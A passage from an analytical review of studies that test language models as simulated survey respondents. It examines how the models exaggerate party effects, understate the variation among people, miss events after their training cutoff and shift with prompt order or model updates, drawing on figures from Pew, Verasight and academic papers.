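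a + c(1 − a)

With a = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the correlation is 0.28, and controlling for the traits reduces it to 0.20. With a = 0.5 and the same c, the correlation is 0.60 and also falls to 0.20 with that control. The larger drop in the second case shows that the traits produce most of the relationship there.

This result also helps to distinguish stereotyping from missing random variation as an explanation. Simulated answers lack some of the random variation in human answers, and that alone would make opinions look more closely related. But if 40 percent of the human variation in the first case were random, removing it would raise the correlation from 0.28 to 0.47. Controlling for traits would then reduce it to 0.36, a drop of 23 percent, compared with 29 percent before. Barrie and Cerina found that the correlations depend more on the traits in simulated data, which stereotyping should cause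 but missing random variation should not.

They also measured the simulated answers along the dimensions on which human answers vary. The models put too much weight on the main dimension and missed smaller ones. Those smaller dimensions may capture mixed views, such as being conservative on taxes but liberal on divorce, and a sample without these dimensions will contain too few people who hold such views.

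Suchecki and Florès (2026) found a similar pattern in Europe in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini personas built from 14,000 European Social Survey participants, 500 from each of 28 countries, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the participants' own. They measured how closely the answers went together using an effective number of dimensions, which would be 15 if all the answers were unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. It was 9.67 for humans, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. If they calculated it from ordinary correlations, these figures imply a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 for humans and 0.36 to 0.38 for the models.

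A Gaussian copula is a statistical method that uses no language model and produces artificial respondents whose answers have roughly the same frequencies and correlations as a human sample. Bang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė in which a copula matched the best language models. This is a demanding comparison for the language models because the copula learns from human answers to the same questions.

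However, a method that ignores the relationships between questions can outperform language models. Suchecki and Florès describe work by Kumagae and Kaneko, who measured how far each real person was from the most similar simulated one across a whole set of answers. Under their main settings, six language models did worse than a method that drew each answer separately at random from the human totals. That method gets every correlation between questions wrong because it sets them all to about zero, but the models' errors did more harm on this measure.

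### Slopes, spread and the share explained

Many studies report how much of the variation in answers a trait explains. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in simulated answers. For confidence in banks, political views explain 1.5 percent of the variation among people and up to 67 percent in a model's answers.

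The result for banks is especially relevant to cross-cutting items because liberals and conservatives differ little in how much they trust banks. Yet in the simulation, political views seem to matter about as much for trust in banks as for gender roles. The simulated correlation with political views is about 2.5 times too strong for gender roles and up to 7 times too strong for trust in banks, as the stereotyping explanation predicts.

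But the explained share can be larger either because a model exaggerates the effect of political views or because it estimates that effect correctly but leaves out most of the other differences between people. On gender roles, the second fault alone would produce a 60 percent share if the remaining variation shrank from 90 units to about 7.

Suchecki and Florès separate the variation that comes from a persona's traits from the variation that remains, measuring both in units of human variance. The traits account for 0.192 of the variance in human answers. In the simulated answers, variation from the traits equals 0.617 of the human variance for Gemini and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. The remaining variation can be calculated from their other figures.

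| In units of human variance | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The simulated answers overstate the coefficients and understate their standard errors. Slopes grow with the square root of the explained variance, so the traits' overall effect is about 1.8 times as strong as it should be in Gemini's answers and 1.6 times in GPT-5-mini's. The standard errors would be only about 58 percent of the human ones for Gemini and 46 percent for GPT-5-mini. The ratio of a typical coefficient to its standard error would therefore be more than three times as large as it should be.

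The table also shows that total spread is a poor check on simulated answers. Gemini's answers vary almost as much as human answers do, but the variation comes from different sources. Asking the same persona repeatedly added only 12 percent of the variation that the traits leave unexplained among humans.

The traits have too strong an effect on the simulated answers, and some of their effects also follow the wrong pattern. A statistical model trained on the human data predicted the typical answer for each set of traits, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with people's real answers. Using the same traits, Gemini and GPT-5-mini reached only 0.28 and 0.26. Suchecki and Florès emphasise that the simulated answers correlated more strongly with the typical answers (0.59 and 0.55) than real people's answers did. But those figures imply that only about half of the trait-driven variation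 in Gemini's answers, and about 40 percent in GPT-5-mini's, followed the human pattern.

### When another trait takes the place of party

Models can rely too much on traits besides party. Suchecki and Florès gave their personas personal values, such as those measured by a standard questionnaire on what people consider important in life. They estimated each trait's contribution by adding the traits in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the prediction. Values accounted for about a third of the predictable part of human answers, more than half of that part for Gemini, and about seven-tenths for GPT-5-mini. The model tended to rely on whichever trait was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed the most influential trait, the model shifted to the next one on 13 of the 15 questions.

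Earlier, in July 2025, Li, Li and Qiu reported a related result in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, using personas that did not mention party. They tested GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the 2020 ANES questions about abortion and unauthorised immigrants. They used 395 personas, one for each combination of sex, race, education and religion found in the survey. They measured the probabilities that the models assigned to each option rather than relying on a single generated answer.

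The researchers checked whether the answers for detailed groups added up to the answers for broader ones. In a real survey they must, since the opinions of women as a whole are the combined opinions of all the smaller groups of women. The simulated answers on abortion failed this check. When personas stated up to three traits, GPT-4 and the largest Llama model mostly chose the option that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When the personas also stated religion, the most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. Adding religion should have divided people more clearly without changing the total so much. As with party, the models seem to have treated a relevant trait as nearly decisive.

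Li, Li and Qiu also counted the groups in which more than 95 percent of answers were the same.

| Groups with near-unanimous answers | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| ANES participants | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 80% | Nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 40% | Nearly 100% |

The human figures are probably too high, because some groups must be very small and a group with one member is always unanimous. The sample has about 6,500 people, an average of 16 per group. The real difference between people and models is therefore likely to be larger than the table shows, and the 70B model's apparent match on abortion is not reassuring.

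The researchers attribute the near-unanimity to training that rewards accuracy. They prove that a model trying to match one person's unknown answer should always choose the most common option. The proof is correct, but it does not describe the main stage of a language model's training. At that stage, the model receives a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If 60 percent of people support a policy and the model gives support a probability of q, its average penalty is

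−(0.6 log q + 0.4 log(1 − q))

This is smallest when q is 0.6, not 1, so training of this sort should teach a model to reproduce the real split if its training text reflects that split. The later training that turns a model into a chatbot is a more plausible cause. Suchecki and Florès cite research by Kirk and colleagues showing that such training makes a model's output less varied, but they caution that this does not prove the training caused their own results.

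Some traits can also have almost no bearing on simulated answers. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and human answers about believing and sharing misinformation, using profiles from three online surveys. The simulated answers depended too much on attitudes and behaviour and hardly at all on personal networks, which were related to the human answers. The paper's analysis of training data suggests that the text links misinformation mainly to attitudes. If so, poor training text may be one reason simulated answers rely too much on a few traits.

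### Mistakes that come from the direction of a scale

A reversed coefficient is not always evidence that a model has learned something false about people. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* reports that five traits, including income and left-right position, predicted human answers within countries with a typical correlation of 0.21. The average correlation between people and their simulated counterparts was only 0.027, and under one combination of model and prompt, the correlation was negative on 11 of 42 questions.

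Some of the worst results were on questions that should have been easy. Predictions based on the five traits had a correlation of 0.47 with how comfortably people felt they could live on their income, but the simulated answers had a correlation of −0.15. The simulated answers on health and interest in politics also correlated negatively with the real ones. The European Social Survey numbers the answers to all three questions from most to least positive, so 1 means very good health and 5 means very bad. If a model used higher numbers for better health, its answers would correlate negatively with the real ones even if it correctly predicted who was healthy. The models may have reversed the scales in this way, but the published correlations cannot confirm it.

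Researchers can make a similar mistake when they score the answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) corrects an earlier audit that had not reversed the scores on questions worded in the opposite direction. After the correction, the language models' scores for reproducing human correlations rose in every condition, typically by 0.37, but the statistical baseline's lead over them grew. One simulated sample also showed six of seven indirect relationships that did not exist in the human data. In such a relationship, one attitude affects another through a third, so a researcher looking for the cause of an opinion could easily have mistaken them for discoveries.

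### Newer models

Bisbee and colleagues repeated part of their test with GPT-4 and found no clear improvement. Its average error was similar to GPT-3.5's, and it still relied too heavily on party. Its scores varied more than human scores for the parties, but less for liberals and conservatives. The researchers collected only one GPT-4 score per person for each of four groups, which may have put it at a slight disadvantage to GPT-3.5, because averaging 30 scores reduces random error. The GPT-3.5 results also changed when the researchers repeated a prompt three months later, so the difference between versions is hard to measure exactly.

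Later models also rely on politics. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) tested GPT-4.1-mini on ten questions from the 2020 ANES. Its measure of difference is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution. With the full persona, the difference from the human answers was 0.090. Removing ideology raised it only to 0.098, but removing party as well raised it to 0.186. Of eight traits, only ideology and party did much to make simulated groups resemble the matching human groups.

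The other traits did so badly partly because the researchers drew each trait independently, so simulated graduates had the same mix of parties and incomes as everyone else, unlike real graduates. Even so, the result agrees with the regressions on GPT-3.5, and the studies by Suchecki and Florès and by Barrie and Cerina found the same general fault in more recent models.

Larger models are not reliably better. In tests by Li, Li and Qiu, the two largest models gave the most uniform answers. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers but was slightly less accurate on abortion.

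Some evidence from experiments is more favourable. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave models the same information that participants had received in a study of how accurate people believe claims to be. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the size of the effects and the differences between types of people varied from model to model. This might be useful for pilot studies where only the direction of an effect matters.

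Attempts to rerun a complete set of published regressions have been less successful. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) describes an attempt at six regressions with 22 coefficients, 13 of them significant among humans. Before additional training, the model never chose one of the possible decisions, which made two regressions impossible to run. Training on human answers made the data more varied, but the simulations still did not reliably reproduce the sign and significance of the human coefficients.

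The evidence therefore gives no sign that newer models have removed the distortion, but it does not show how large the distortion is in the strongest models of 2026. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini are smaller models from 2025, and the studies use different questions and personas, so comparing them cannot show whether the distortion is shrinking. Bisbee and colleagues have published their prompts and code, so another team could run the same 22 regressions with a current model and compare the coefficients.

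## New issues and events after the training data ends

Even the newest model's training text ends some months before a survey asks about current events. Researchers often call questions about these events "novel", but the word covers three situations, each of which tests a different explanation.

- An issue may be new to the public. Pollsters have rarely asked about it and many people have not thought about it, although the training text may discuss it. Such issues test whether thin training text causes the errors.
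- An event may happen after the knowledge cutoff. The model then has only the persona and the wording of the question to go on, so such events test whether it falls back on party stereotypes.
- Opinion may move on an old question. The model has plenty of text about it, but the text is out of date. If that is the whole problem, the simulated share should match the human share from around the time of the cutoff.

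These situations can overlap. The zoning question in Verasight's 2025 test was an example of the first two at once.

### ChatGPT and the war in Ukraine

*Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling* (Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's answers with responses to seven questions in the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. The model's training text ended in September 2021, about a year before the survey. Each prompt described a person's age, gender, race and ideology, but not their party. It asked for a letter to the editor from that person's point of view, starting with a number that summarised their position. The researchers collected 100 letters per question for each of 80 combinations of traits.

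They then compared the average position of five ideological groups, from very liberal to very conservative. These are the results for six of the questions, with the error given as a percentage of the human score:

| Question | Correlation across the five groups | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all abortions | 0.98 | 6% |
| Approval of the Supreme Court | 0.97 | 10% or less |
| How safe the police make people feel | 0.93 | 38% |
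| Background checks on gun buyers under 21 | 0.91 | 29% |
| More fossil fuel production | 0.86 | 23% |
| Imports of prescription drugs | 0.67 | 31% |

With only five groups, a high correlation is easy to get. If human support rises evenly from one end of the scale to the other, a model that puts both liberal groups at one extreme, both conservative groups at the other and moderates halfway between will still have a correlation of 0.95. GPT-3.5's answers on background checks followed a similar pattern, changing abruptly between groups where human opinion changed gradually. The model also greatly underestimated overall support.

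The Supreme Court question shows that an event after the cutoff doesn't always make a model's answers wrong. The Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, nine months after the training text ended. But the decision pleased conservatives and angered liberals, so a model relying on older political divisions would still have been roughly right.

The seventh question was whether the United States should stay out of the war after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Older divisions were a misleading guide to the answers, because people of every ideology mostly supported American involvement. GPT-3.5 estimated much lower support and large differences between groups, with very liberal respondents especially likely to oppose involvement. In one letter, a young liberal man argues that his country should not "act as the world's police force". Sanders and colleagues think the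 model carried over the left's opposition to earlier wars, such as the one in Iraq.

The letters help check the scores because GPT-3.5 sometimes reversed the scale's numbering in early trials. If a low score comes with a letter against involvement, the score was not reversed.

The human figures on Ukraine probably overstate support for involvement. People could select "not get involved" from a list of responses to the invasion, and the researchers seem to have counted everyone who left it unselected as strongly disagreeing with it, though some of those people may have had no view. However, this cannot explain why the simulated liberals and conservatives were so far apart.

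The training cutoff cannot be the only reason GPT-3.5 exaggerated ideological differences on Ukraine, because it also exaggerated them on background checks and drug imports, which Americans had debated for years before 2021. The model probably tended to exaggerate such differences in general, and its training data had no text about the war that could have corrected this tendency on Ukraine.

Two of the researchers later returned to this error in *Using AI for Political Polling* (Berger, Schneier and colleagues), which calls the simulated pattern of dovish liberals and hawkish conservatives "exactly wrong in the politics of today". The 2022 survey found hardly any ideological difference because many conservatives had not yet turned against support for Ukraine. The correct answer therefore changed more than once within a few years, and a model trained at any one point would have been right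 for only part of that time.

### A president's falling approval

Approval of Donald Trump is an example of opinion moving on an old question. Morris and colleagues note that models can learn from thousands of published polls about him. Pew Research Center nevertheless found large errors in 2026:

| Approve of Trump | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, February 2025 | 47% | 10% | 84% |
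| People, April 2025 | 40% | 7% | 75% |
| People, June 2025 | 41% | 7% | 80% |
| People, August 2025 | 38% | 6% | 74% |
| People, January 2026 | 37% | 6% | 72% |
| Twins, January 2026 | 46% | 7% | 88% |
| People, April 2026 | 34% | 5% | 69% |
| Twins, April 2026 | 46% | 8% | 88% |

The twins matched Democrats' approval to within 3 points but overstated Republicans' approval by 16 points in January and 19 in April. The simulated total stayed at 46 percent, which is unsurprising because neither the model nor the type of persona had changed. It is less clear why the total was so high to begin with.

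Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Opus 4.6, Pew's main model. We can therefore divide the error into two parts:

simulated share − human share now = (simulated share − human share at the cutoff) + (human share at the cutoff − human share now)

For April 2026, only 4 of the 12 points come from a fall in approval after the model's training data ended. For January, the figure is 1 of 9 points.

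The model's answers may reflect public opinion from a little before August, because people keep writing about events for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered. If the answers reflect opinion from April or June 2025, later changes would account for 6 or 7 of the 12 points in April and 3 or 4 of the 9 in January. At least 5 points would remain unexplained in both months. No date explains why 88 percent of Republican twins approved, because approval among actual Republicans never exceeded 84 percent in Pew's polls during this term.

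The models' tendency to choose the most likely answer explains this better. In January, 84 percent of people who had voted for Trump in 2024 approved of him, according to Pew Research Center. The twins' prompts stated how each person had voted, and 99 percent of the simulated Trump voters approved when Claude answered for them, compared with 97 percent for GPT-5.1. A model that gives every Trump voter the most common answer would produce about the same result until fewer than half of real Trump voters approved. A fall from 84 to 69 percent among Republicans might therefore hardly change the simulated total, however recent the training text.

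Verasight's 2026 test supports this explanation, because it asked for probabilities and was much closer on Trump's approval, although it also used different personas.

Presidential approval is about as closely tied to party as any survey question, and the twins correctly showed which party approved. But knowing people's party does not show how many of a president's own supporters have stopped approving of him, which is what changes from month to month. Verasight's simulated Senate electorate, whose personas were also tied to the 2024 vote, leaned too Republican in the 2026 midterms.

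### Masked officers, Iran and data centers

Pew Research Center also asked about events in the news. The party gaps here come from its figures for Democrats and Republicans:

| Question | People | Twins | Party gap, people | Party gap, twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38% | 17% | 56 points | 34 points |
| Acceptable for people to film immigration officers | 74% | 86% | 28 points | 27 points |
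| Approve of US strikes on Iran | 36% | 48% | 58 points | 84 points |
| Confident in Trump's decisions on Iran | 35% | 45% | 59 points | 85 points |
| US is doing enough to prevent civilian casualties | 41% | 51% | 46 points | 84 points |
| Conflict will make the Iranian people worse off | 36% | 55% | 39 points | 81 points |

The conflict with Iran began on February 28, 2026, half a year after Claude's training data ended. On the four Iran questions, the party gap ranged from 39 to 59 points among humans and from 81 to 85 points among their simulated twins. The twins answered almost as if all four questions were about which party they supported.

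Pew says the twins overstated support for the conflict. That fits the first three Iran questions, where the errors came mainly from simulated Republicans. On the fourth, the twins' answers were too pessimistic, because 94 percent of simulated Democrats expected the Iranian people to be worse off, compared with 56 percent of real Democrats.

Stereotyping would produce these results, but so would choosing the most likely answer, because most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides on each question.

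The question about filming officers can separate the two explanations in the same way as the invented parking question, because most people in both parties found filming acceptable. The simulated gap between the parties was almost exactly right, rather than missing or too wide, but the twins in both parties were 11 or 12 points too favourable. Neither explanation predicts this. Perhaps the model's answers followed the general principle that citizens may record officials, which appeals to people in both parties, and did not reflect how some of them felt about this particular dispute.

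Something similar may have happened with face coverings worn by immigration officers. The model got the majority view among Republicans wrong: 67 percent of Republicans found the masks acceptable, but only 35 percent of their twins did. A party stereotype should have made the twins more supportive of the officers. Many Republicans may have accepted the masks because they supported the administration's campaign of immigration arrests, which became much more controversial in the winter of 2025–26, after the training data ended.

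But the date of the controversy cannot be the full explanation. Pew Research Center lists the question about face coverings among those that at least one of its two models answered accurately. Since Claude was 21 points off, that model was presumably GPT-5.1. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, so its training data could not have included that winter's events either.

Data centers are a better example of an issue that was new to much of the public. When Pew asked how much people had heard about them, 25 percent said a lot, 49 percent a little and 26 percent nothing. Among the twins, 3 percent said a lot, 94 percent a little and 3 percent nothing. The average error was 30 points, far larger than on most of Pew's questions. Yet the twins' most common answer matched the most common human answer, so the model may have estimated well what a typical person had heard and given that answer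 for nearly everyone. Verasight, which asked for probabilities, had an error less than half as large on its similar question about the strike on Venezuela.

Pew cautions that its model missed unusual turns in opinion "especially – but not always" when they came after the training cutoff. A broader comparison supports this caution. The three surveys included more than 120 questions that Pew had asked before. The model's average error on those was 12 points, the same as on all nearly 300 questions, so its average error on the questions Pew was asking for the first time must also have been about 12 points.

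This counts against Verasight's conclusion, drawn from a much smaller test, that simulated respondents do well only on familiar questions. But a question that Pew has asked once before is not necessarily familiar, and the new questions may have been easier in other ways. Pew also found that the error did not depend on how much opinion had changed since it first asked a question. Much of that change probably happened before the cutoff, so the model could have learned about it, and the finding is only weak evidence about later changes.

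### Facial recognition in four countries

An issue can be fairly new to the public even though a model's training text covers it well. Ma (2025) studied opinion on facial recognition in *Evaluating Silicon Sampling*, using a survey of 6,076 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey's results appeared in 2021, and Ma ran the simulations in February 2025 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, so the knowledge cutoff should not have mattered.

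People rated their acceptance of facial recognition from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly accept) in general, in public places and in private settings. One set of personas stated age, gender, income, education, ethnic minority status and whether the person lived in a town or the country. A second set described the person's experience and views of the technology, such as how often they used it, whether they thought it was reliable and where it might be useful. A third set combined the two, and none of the sets mentioned party.

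Ma scored the match for individuals with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the answers of person and twin) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. Squaring the gaps means that a twin who is three steps away from the person counts nine times as much as a twin who is one step away. Averaged over the three questions, the scores were as follows:

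| Weighted kappa | Demographic traits | Views of the technology | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Given only demographic traits, the models could hardly distinguish supporters of facial recognition from opponents. Adding the persona's views of the technology made a large difference, as the missing-information explanation predicts. But someone who calls facial recognition efficient, reliable and useful in airports has nearly said they accept it, so these views made the question easier, just as knowing someone's party makes it easier to predict their vote.

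The demographic test may also have been harder than necessary. Neither Ma's list of traits nor the printed example of a persona includes the person's country. If acceptance differs much between China and Germany, the models lacked one of the most useful facts about each person.

Ma also did not compare the models with a statistical model given the same facts, so we cannot tell whether a kappa of 0.4 is close to the best possible. Such a comparison should be easy to make, because the original survey team had used the same traits and views to explain acceptance. The study shows that models can use relevant opinions on a subject with no obvious party line. It provides little evidence about recent events, because the added "context" was each person's own views, not news.

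### Whether news and web search solve the problem

Berger and colleagues argue that the failure on Ukraine can be fixed. A simulated respondent could search the web before answering, or read the news outlets that a real person of the same type would follow. The model would then no longer depend on old training text.

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) offer one of the few tests of this idea in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* They used a public collection of answers that several models, some with internet access and some without, gave almost every day during the 2024 presidential campaign. The prompts contained no personas and asked each model to predict the percentage of voters who would tell an exit poll that they had a favorable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Because the answers date from the campaign, no model could look up later results.

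The researchers compared nine versions of the models with five polls from July to October. All nine overestimated Harris's favorability. The typical prediction was around 60 percent, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and two versions of GPT-4 predicted more than 80 percent. The predictions for Trump were much closer to one another, and were too high compared with some polls and too low compared with others. The polls covered adults, registered voters or likely voters rather than people leaving polling stations in November, which could explain small differences but not a prediction of 80 percent for Harris.

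Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had much more text about Trump's popularity than about Harris's. This could explain why the models disagreed more about Harris, but old text should have made their predictions of her favorability too low, because most polls put it at about 40 percent or less before she became the candidate in July 2024. Unrepresentative text and training that steers models toward answers people find acceptable are more plausible causes. Some models also refused to answer, and those that answered may have been unusually prone to confident guesses.

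Internet access did not consistently reduce these errors. Parikh and colleagues report that models with access changed their predictions more often but were wrong in the same direction. The models were from 2024 and had fairly simple search tools, so a current system might do much better. Adding recent news did not clearly improve the House forecast by Jonaitis and colleagues either.

If a better system did match the polls, it might have predicted how people would react to events, or it might just have copied the number from a poll. In one answer that Parikh and colleagues print, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicts 42 percent for Harris "based on current polling trends," assuming a slight improvement. That is a sensible way to forecast, but it depends on someone having already interviewed real people. A pollster who wants to replace those interviews needs a model that works on questions nobody has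 asked yet.

Researchers could test this with a survey whose results are not yet public. They would give the same simulated respondents four versions of the prompt, containing no added material, a neutral news report, published polls on related questions, or both the report and the polls. If the news report alone improved the answers to a question on which no pollster had published results, the model would be doing some reasoning about opinion. If the answers improved only when the prompt contained polls, it would be repeating what pollsters had already found. This design is practical, since Pew ran its March and April simulations soon after the human surveys closed, but none of the studies here has tried it.

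Even a perfect search would leave some errors, because a model that finds a poll showing 69 percent approval among Republicans can still answer "approve" for every simulated Republican.

Adding news to prompts can also make simulated respondents too well informed. About a quarter of Americans had heard nothing about data centers, and the twins already understated that group by 23 points. If every prompt included an article on the subject, the group would probably disappear. On questions of opinion, Zaller and Feldman argue that people answer from whatever comes to mind, so an article in the prompt could bring the same few ideas to mind for everyone. Giving each simulated respondent only the news that a similar person would have seen might avoid these problems, but researchers would probably have to ask people first to learn who had seen what.

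## Changes of wording, order and model version

A simulated sample can match a human poll by luck. To check for this, researchers keep the people and the question the same, change something that should not affect the answer, and measure how far the result moves. A 61-year-old Republican holds the same opinions whether her persona lists her age or her party first. If reordering those facts changes simulated support for a policy by ten points, at least one of the two results is wrong by five points or more. The check requires no human answers, so researchers can also use it on questions no pollster has asked.

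### Which changes should matter

People's answers also depend on how a survey asks its questions. In the Cold War experiment on communist reporters, asking another question first nearly doubled support for letting them in. The human research that Shor and colleagues cite includes a well-known example of a wording effect. In American surveys from the 1980s, the share of people who said the government spent too little was about 40 points higher for "assistance to the poor" than for "welfare". A simulated sample that gave the same answer to both versions would be stable, but it would be off by at least about 20 points on one of them.

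A change that affects people's answers should affect simulated answers by the same amount. If a change doesn't affect people's answers, or has no counterpart in a human interview, the simulated result should vary only by chance.

Models can overlook changes in a prompt's meaning and also react to changes that leave its meaning intact. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, describes an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which slight rewording changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their judgments, but the models rated both versions nearly identically. Other research that Cummins cites found large effects from a prompt's formatting.

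A fair test must also allow for chance. If a share c of people change their answers at random between two interviews, the share of a sample of n people who support a policy will change by an amount with a standard deviation of

√(c / n)

Jenke and King found that 23 percent of people changed their answer within minutes. At that rate, if people switch between two answers independently and equally often in each direction, the change in the share choosing either answer has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points for 200 people and 0.7 points for 5,000.

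### The same facts in a different order

Shor and colleagues took 200 of their personas, put each one's demographic and ideological details in 100 random orders, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer all 30 of their policy questions each time. The gap between the lowest and highest support for a policy ranged from 5.9 to 19.9 points, and it was at least 10 points for 13 of the 30 policies.

| Policy | Average support | Lowest and highest | Standard deviation | Limit for independent answers |
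|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion for rape, incest or danger to the mother's life | 30.6% | 21.2% and 41.1% | 4.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Abortion for danger to the mother's life | 22.7% | 13.3% and 32.0% | 3.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Less spending on police | 45.0% | 36.2% and 52.3% | 3.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Joining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 52.1% | 44.4% and 58.4% | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |
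| Background checks for gun buyers | 92.3% | 86.3% and 97.9% | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| More border patrols | 34.6% | 32.1% and 38.1% | 1.3 points | 3.4 points |

The gap between the extremes of 100 runs overstates the problem for most researchers, who use a single order. The highest and lowest of 100 draws from a normal distribution are typically about five standard deviations apart, which roughly matches the table. Two orders picked at random would differ by about 1.5 points on border patrols and 4.5 points on abortion in cases of rape, incest or danger to life.

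Some of the movement may be random variation, because the draft reports no repeated runs in a fixed order. But there is a limit to how much such variation can explain. If each of n personas varies independently, the standard deviation of total support cannot exceed

√(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is average support. The last column of the table gives this limit. The actual figure is above it on four of the 30 issues: the two abortion questions in the table, background checks and mental health spending. On those issues, many personas must have shifted together, as a change of order could make them do. On the other 26, the order may have mattered too, but these figures cannot prove it.

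Shor and colleagues' conclusion that the answers are "not at all" stable seems too strong. If 200 people changed their answers as often as those in Jenke and King's surveys, the standard deviation for a single interview would be 2.4 points, and GPT-3.5's exceeded that on only four issues. This comparison may favor the model, since many of Jenke and King's questions involved unfamiliar choices. The experiment tested only GPT-3.5, so it cannot show which models are most sensitive to order.

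### Answer order and option labels

Shor and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave language models questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The models favoured options in certain positions or with certain labels, such as the letter A. When the researchers randomised the order of the options, models of all sizes chose each option about equally often, so their apparent answers had come largely from the labels.

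A simple example shows why randomising the order does not fully solve this. Suppose a model picks the first of two options in a share f of cases, whatever that option is, and otherwise supports a policy at the correct rate p. Its support for the policy is then

f + (1 − f)p if "support" always comes first

(1 − f)p if "support" always comes last

f/2 + (1 − f)p if each order is equally common

Suppose a model picks the first of two options 20 percent of the time regardless of content, and otherwise picks option A 30 percent of the time. Option A then gets 44 percent when listed first, 24 percent when listed second, and 34 percent when the order is randomised. Randomising removes the advantage of coming first, but it still pulls the result toward an even split. If the model always picked the first option, the randomised result would be 50 percent on every question.

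In 2024, Tjuatja and colleagues made a fairer comparison between models and people. They paired ordinary survey questions with versions altered to trigger a known human bias, such as favoring an answer because of its place in the list. They also added typing errors and scrambled letters, which people generally ignore. Most of the models did not change their answers as people do, and they often changed them in response to the errors.

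Cummins cites a more recent study, by Lutz and colleagues in 2025, in which careful prompts brought some models close to human answers, but minor format changes could still have large effects. Recent polling tests mostly take precautions over answer order. Verasight randomly reversed the scale for approval of Trump. Pew Research Center showed each twin the answers in the same order as its human counterpart, partly to find out whether twins show the same order effects as people.

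Reversing a scale cannot correct a model's tendency to choose the middle or the ends, because the same options remain in the middle and at the ends. Pew found both tendencies when it compared two newer models.

### The same prompt in April and July

A result can also change when the researcher uses the same prompt and model name. Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler version of their feeling-thermometer prompt through GPT-3.5 Turbo in April, June and July 2023. OpenAI updated the model on June 25 without changing its name.

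The researchers compared the runs with an equation of the form

later score = a + b × April score

If every score stayed the same, b would be 1. But random variation alone makes b smaller, because an unusually cold score in one run tends to be followed by a more ordinary one in the next. The researchers therefore drew random samples from the April data to get a baseline. In June, b was 0.93, no different from that baseline. In July, after the update, b was much lower. The coldest scores had risen, and the warmest had fallen by less.

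Anyone who used these runs to track public feeling would have concluded that Americans became less hostile between April and July. Bisbee and colleagues could not tell what caused the change. OpenAI might have trained the model further to avoid harsh language or added new text.

Keeping the same model prevents false trends of this kind, but it can hide real ones. In Pew Research Center surveys, approval of Trump fell between January and April 2026, but approval among Claude's twins did not change.

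Unannounced updates also prevent replication. If a second team gets different results from the same prompt, it cannot tell whether the first team made a mistake, the difference arose by chance, or the company changed the model. The original data may still be available, but nobody can ask new questions of a model that no longer exists. Dated versions, several of which Cummins used, help until companies withdraw them. OpenAI had promised to keep the earlier GPT-3.5 available only until September 2023. Researchers can keep a copy of an open model indefinitely, though running a large one takes expensive hardware and more programming skill.

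### Two models and the same 6,700 people

For its January 2026 survey, Pew Research Center simulated the same 6,700 people with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Both models received the same detailed profiles. The average error was 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Claude.

The similar averages say little about whether the models agreed with each other. If one model errs upward where the other errs downward, their answers could differ by as much as 13.3 + 11.4 = 24.7 points on average. On several questions, the actual differences were at least that large:

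| | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Their political side has been losing more often than winning | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| There are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |

Pew has asked these questions for years, so a shortage of training text is unlikely to be the explanation. On the first two, GPT-5.1 gave the majority answer for everyone, the kind of false consensus that comes from choosing the most likely answer. Claude avoided this on both questions, but its twins were nearly unanimous on others, such as the one about trade with China.

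On abortion, the models had almost the same average error but reached opposite conclusions:

| Abortion should be | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
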